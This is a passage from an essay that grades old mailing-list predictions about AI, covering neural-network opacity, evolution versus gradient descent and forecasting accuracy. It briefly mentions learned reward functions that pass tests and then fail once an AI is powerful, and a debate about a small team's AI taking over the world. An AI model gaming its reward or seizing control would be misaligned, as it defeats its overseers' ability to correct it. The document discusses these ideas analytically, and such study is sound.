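The kind of claim also matters. Leitl's statement that human-coded AI would never become relevant is a forecast about what people will build. Wilson's view of learning methods is a conditional claim about what happens if somebody builds an AI in a certain way. Yudkowsky's advice to treat neural networks as a last resort is a recommendation, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false.

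Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest looking for a version of such an argument that events could refute, without unreasonably weakening or strengthening it. Yudkowsky gave one when he told Jenkins that people would have to untangle an evolved mind before they could make basic improvements to it. Developers have since tested this on trained networks.

People on the lists compared learned systems with minds built to Yudkowsky's 2001 plan or under Wilson's restrictions. Companies have trained enormous networks, so there is plenty of evidence about learned systems. Nobody has built the other kind of mind, so conditional claims about it can't be scored yet, and it is still unknown whether its makers could read its goals.

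### Twelve claims

The last column gives the confidence in each verdict, not how sure the person was at the time.

| Who and when | Claim in brief | Kind | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Sept 1998 | Nobody can make basic improvements to a tangled mind without untangling it | Conditional | Wrong: developers do it by retraining | High |
| Leitl, Sept 1999 | Human-coded AI will "never become relevant" | Forecast | Right so far: the leading systems are trained | High |
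| Leitl, May 2000 | Simulated evolution is the way to machine intelligence | Forecast | Wrong so far: gradient descent got much further | High |
| Hibbard, May 2003 | Only wealthy organisations will be able to afford the most powerful AIs | Forecast | Right: the largest machines cost billions | High |
| Yudkowsky, May 2003 | An AI that learns values from signs of happiness will seem to work, then fail without warning once it is powerful | Conditional | Partly right: learned rewards have failed after passing tests, but people noticed | Medium |
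| Wilson, Sept 2005 | Powerful learning methods are difficult or impossible to use in a causally clean design | Conditional | Right so far: networks with few connections are clearer but cost far more to train | Medium |
| Loosemore, Sept 2005 | Nobody can guarantee in advance that a learning AI will be Friendly | Conditional | Right so far: no guarantee exists, though nobody has proved it impossible | Low |
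| Mahoney, Nov 2006 | Opaque models, judged by black-box tests, will be fundamental to AGI | Forecast | Right so far: this describes language models | High |
| Mahoney, Nov 2006 | An adult-level language model will fit on a PC and take three years to train there | Forecast | Wrong: small models fit, but training takes far more computing | High |
| Mahoney, Nov 2006 | Looking inside a trained AI gains nothing over working on its training data | Conditional | Depends on what "opaque" means | Medium |
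| Waser, Nov 2006 | An AGI's internal state will explain its decisions | Conditional | Mostly wrong so far: researchers can explain some answers, and only in part | Medium |
| Ratcliff, Nov 2006 | Nobody can create a training set with thousands of examples of each piece of common sense | Forecast | Wrong: people had already written one on the web | High |

Five claims were right or are right so far, and five were wrong or mostly wrong. Hibbard's argument that a very capable AI could not mistake tiny figures for people would count as a sixth wrong claim. It is left out because the same evidence supports Yudkowsky's 2003 claim, so including both would count the same events twice.

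AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, complicates the verdict on evolution. It improves programs by changing them, scoring the results and keeping the best. But a language model proposes the changes, so the system is closer to the "intelligent" mutations Yudkowsky described in 2000 than to Leitl's random ones. It also needs a trained network before it can start.

### Right about opacity, wrong about the method

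Leitl correctly expected AI to be opaque, but he expected it to come from evolution. Yudkowsky also thought neural networks were opaque, and concluded that people should build AI some other way. Wilson believed there were good replacements for the learning methods he had ruled out, but nobody has yet found any that perform as well.

Ratcliff made the opposite mistake when he wrote in November 2006 that he could see no "fathomable" way for a neural network to become a full AGI by itself. Today's language models can do far more than the vision and character recognition he thought networks were good for, though people still dispute whether they count as AGI. Mahoney came closest to being right about both questions. He answered Ratcliff that the only working model of intelligence, the brain, was based on neural networks, and added, "Just because we can't understand it doesn't mean it is wrong."

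Opacity was easier to foresee than the winning method. If nobody writes a system's detailed workings, nobody knows them at the start, whether the system came from evolution, gradient descent or some method not yet invented. Picking the winner required knowing how well each method would perform with millions of times more computing power, which nobody on the lists could test. Leitl's correct forecast of opacity is therefore a poor reason to trust his forecast of the winning method.

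### Four meanings of "opaque"

Mahoney used "opaque" in more than one sense, sometimes in the same message. On 14 November 2006 he gave his formal definition, which compares working on a system's internals with working on its training data. A few sentences later he said that people can't "read, write, or know all of it", which is true of almost any large system, including an ordinary library.

Suppose that investigators look into 100 faults in a language model. One team works inside the network and another works only on the training data. The inside team gets a better result for 10 faults, an equal result for 30 and a worse one for 60. In all 10 of its successes, it finds the cause sooner but then corrects it by changing the data. The verdict depends on the definition:

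| What "opaque" means | The imaginary model | Today's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Working inside never does better | Not opaque: there are 10 exceptions | Probably not opaque, given the case of the Russian answers |
| Working inside usually does no better | Opaque: this is true of 90 faults | Unknown: no one has compared the two on a representative set of faults |
| Correcting the internals does no better than correcting the data | Opaque | Opaque so far, for most purposes |
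| Nobody can know everything it has learned | Opaque, whatever the teams find | Opaque |

Mahoney is therefore probably wrong by his own formal definition and right by the looser one. The formal version could still hold because of an exception he made on 15 November, when he wrote that people could not debug the learned knowledge but that "a more powerful AGI could do it". Researchers found the cause of the Russian answers with the help of descriptions written by a trained copy of the model. Mahoney could say that a machine had done the reading, while Waser could count the trained copy as the "moderately decent set of tools" he had asked for.

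### Yudkowsky's record on neural networks

Yudkowsky still doubted neural networks ten years after he called them a last resort. In a December 2008 blog post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he recalled talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky had replied that people's ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work. This is true, but deep learning has shown that a network can work even when its makers don't understand how.

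That debate was mainly about whether a small team could suddenly produce an AI that would take over the world. Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Despite its long lead, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community.

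Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's side of the debate in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He quotes Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers with some deep insights create an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel dates this to the 2008 debate, but the page he cites is from the transcript of a 2011 rematch. Since then, AI progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks this fits Hanson's side better, although Hanson also praised Cyc, which now looks like a dead end.

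Yudkowsky disagrees about who won. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, supported his side because one fairly simple design had achieved so much without human examples. He later repeated that he had come off better than Hanson. In the same comment he credited other people with the bold, correct predictions about neural networks. He named Demis Hassabis, who predicted that deep learning would work at all, and Dario Amodei, who predicted that adding more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a March 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get.

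He has changed his mind less about opacity. In January 2026 he debated three other well-known Extropians at an online reunion, where he called language models black boxes and said that this was why Friendly AI had failed as a project. In 1998 he had thought that opacity would make networks a poor route to AI, but he now thinks that they can lead to AI and that their opacity makes this deadly. Others at the reunion suggested that developers would use today's models to build a transparent "white box" AGI. *An extropian festival* (2026), Mindplex's article on the reunion, takes the optimists' side but calls this doubtful, because all sufficiently complex systems must be black boxes to some degree, much as Mahoney had argued twenty years before.

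### What to make of the misses

Garfinkel's review also covers predictions with dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought someone would almost certainly misuse it, perhaps to destroy the planet. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts failed. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and that his estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other well-informed people.

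He acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. He had deliberately picked poor predictions, including one Yudkowsky made at about twenty, and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He hadn't properly read some of the technical work he criticised. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Most people with no such misses, he argued, had simply never made a big claim. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his general outlook seriously. In one example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind his research and everyone else thinks they have a 10% chance of being right. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight gets:

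0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice the 10% the reader would get by ignoring him. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about funding research in a field this uncertain. Another commenter answered that the differences were often far larger. Preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the risk is below 50%.

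Garfinkel replied to Ngo that being an innovative thinker is different from having accurate probabilities, and the lists support his point. They were a poor guide to when AI would arrive or what it would be made of, but they raised questions worth studying. Yudkowsky and Hibbard, for example, were arguing about learned rewards long before companies used them to train chatbots.

### How much twelve claims can show

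If the twelve claims were a random sample, five successes out of ten clear verdicts would be consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. Bryce Space and Technology, a consulting firm, set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts, enough to measure a success rate to within about five percentage points.

The claims are also far from random. They come from about 256,000 Extropians messages and two other archives, and people remember them because they bear on what happened later. Suppose that 2,000 people each answered five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. The number with a perfect record would be about:

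2,000 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 62

A reader who found one of those 62 in the archive might credit them with unusual foresight. Mahoney gave reasons and described a method in some detail, so he was not guessing at random. But the example shows why one impressive record from a large archive is weak evidence of skill. The claims of the eight people in the table are also not independent evidence, because these people read and answered one another. Waser and Ratcliff made their claims in reply to Mahoney's.

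Knowing that deep learning won also changes how the messages read. Leitl's "boundary conditions for emergence" now sounds like a description of training a network, although he wrote it in defence of evolution. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it, or at least asking whether it would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury. It is harder for a reader to set aside knowledge of the outcome than knowledge of who made the prediction.

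Some people were right for reasons that would have misled them on related questions. Mahoney, for example, was right about opacity but attributed it to size. If size were the reason, small networks would be easy to read, but researchers have to work hard to explain even those.

### When graders disagree

Even with a full list of predictions, the score depends on who grades them. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, wrote that 115 of Ray Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were off by only a year or two, for an accuracy of 86%. Dan Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and, in *futurist predictions*, put the accuracy at 7%.

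Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019 were rated strongly wrong. An earlier assessment found that Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong.

Kurzweil's poor overall score hides an important forecast that he got partly right. He expected that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. He was right about neural nets, which Yudkowsky called a last resort, but wrong about genetic algorithms, which Leitl preferred. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that people in 1999 would have dismissed the forecast even without the part about genetic algorithms. The commenter also thought that Kurzweil had been much better on software than on hardware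 and biology.

Luu graded other futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time and Patrick Dixon 10%. He gave 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer, and 100% to Bryan Caplan, an economist who mostly made cautious predictions and took the other side of bad bets. A high score can therefore mean that someone only predicted what was likely. Luu found that the better forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their errors. He admitted that he had picked them from memory because he already thought they had decent records, so his sample can't be used to estimate how common good forecasters are.

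Open Philanthropy describes an older set of forecasts, a 1967 list by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 technologies that they expected by 2000. Richard Albright later asked a panel to judge the list, and its members differed greatly over how many of the technologies had appeared. He reported that fewer than half of the total had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Those two fields followed steady trends that a forecaster could extend, while people on the mailing lists were arguing about how to build a mind and had no such trend to use.

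### Predictions with dates

In 1995 seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. Their answers, which *A double feature on the Extropians* revisits, covered indefinite lifespans and machines that would consume asteroids and reproduce. Neither exists in 2026, so every date that has passed was too early, and the later ones can't be judged yet.

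This makes forecasters look more optimistic than they may have been. Suppose half of a group predicts a technology for 2010 and half for 2060, and it arrives in 2040. In 2026 a grader can see that the first half was wrong, but the second half's error won't show until 2040. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list from August 2026, has the same bias. It names 23 people whose deadlines passed unmet, and all but one had expected too much too soon. The list includes only failures, so it can't show how often people were right.

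Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid picking only hits or misses by using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

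The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, they had misread a column in the spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert, and Kurzweil and at least four others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. For AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong divided an edited version of the data by occupation:

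| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people most like the AGI list's members were the most optimistic. The table can't show whether they were also the least accurate, because many of the dates had not yet passed and some of the groups were very small.

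Published predictions may also misrepresent what most researchers thought. The few known from before 1980 gave dates that were too early. But a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people as those predictions, and it suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database apparently counts the whole survey as one prediction. The mailing lists have a similar problem, because people who thought AI was a century away had little reason to join.

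Armstrong and Sotala's more general argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who rejected neural networks on the Extropians list in 1998 had to wait until at least 2012 for a clear answer. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and found that experts were generally overconfident.

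Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished steady work, which managers can often schedule, from insight, which is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

### Forecasts that can be checked sooner

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. It asked them for probabilities, so it could score how far off they were. A common method is the Brier score:

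score = (outcome − probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, so their scores were:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95
- specialists: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

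A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, while the early Yudkowsky had expected faster, so it would be a mistake to correct every AI forecast in the same direction.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, erred the other way. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. Early in 2026 it graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as in the story. It judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

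A reader objected that some of those events were too vague to grade. In the story, for example, one company led by a few months, but by then different companies were ahead in different areas. Although the group had made many specific predictions, it still had trouble with vagueness, which also makes Waser's and Loosemore's predictions hard to score. But within a year the group could compare its numbers with events and adjust its later forecasts.
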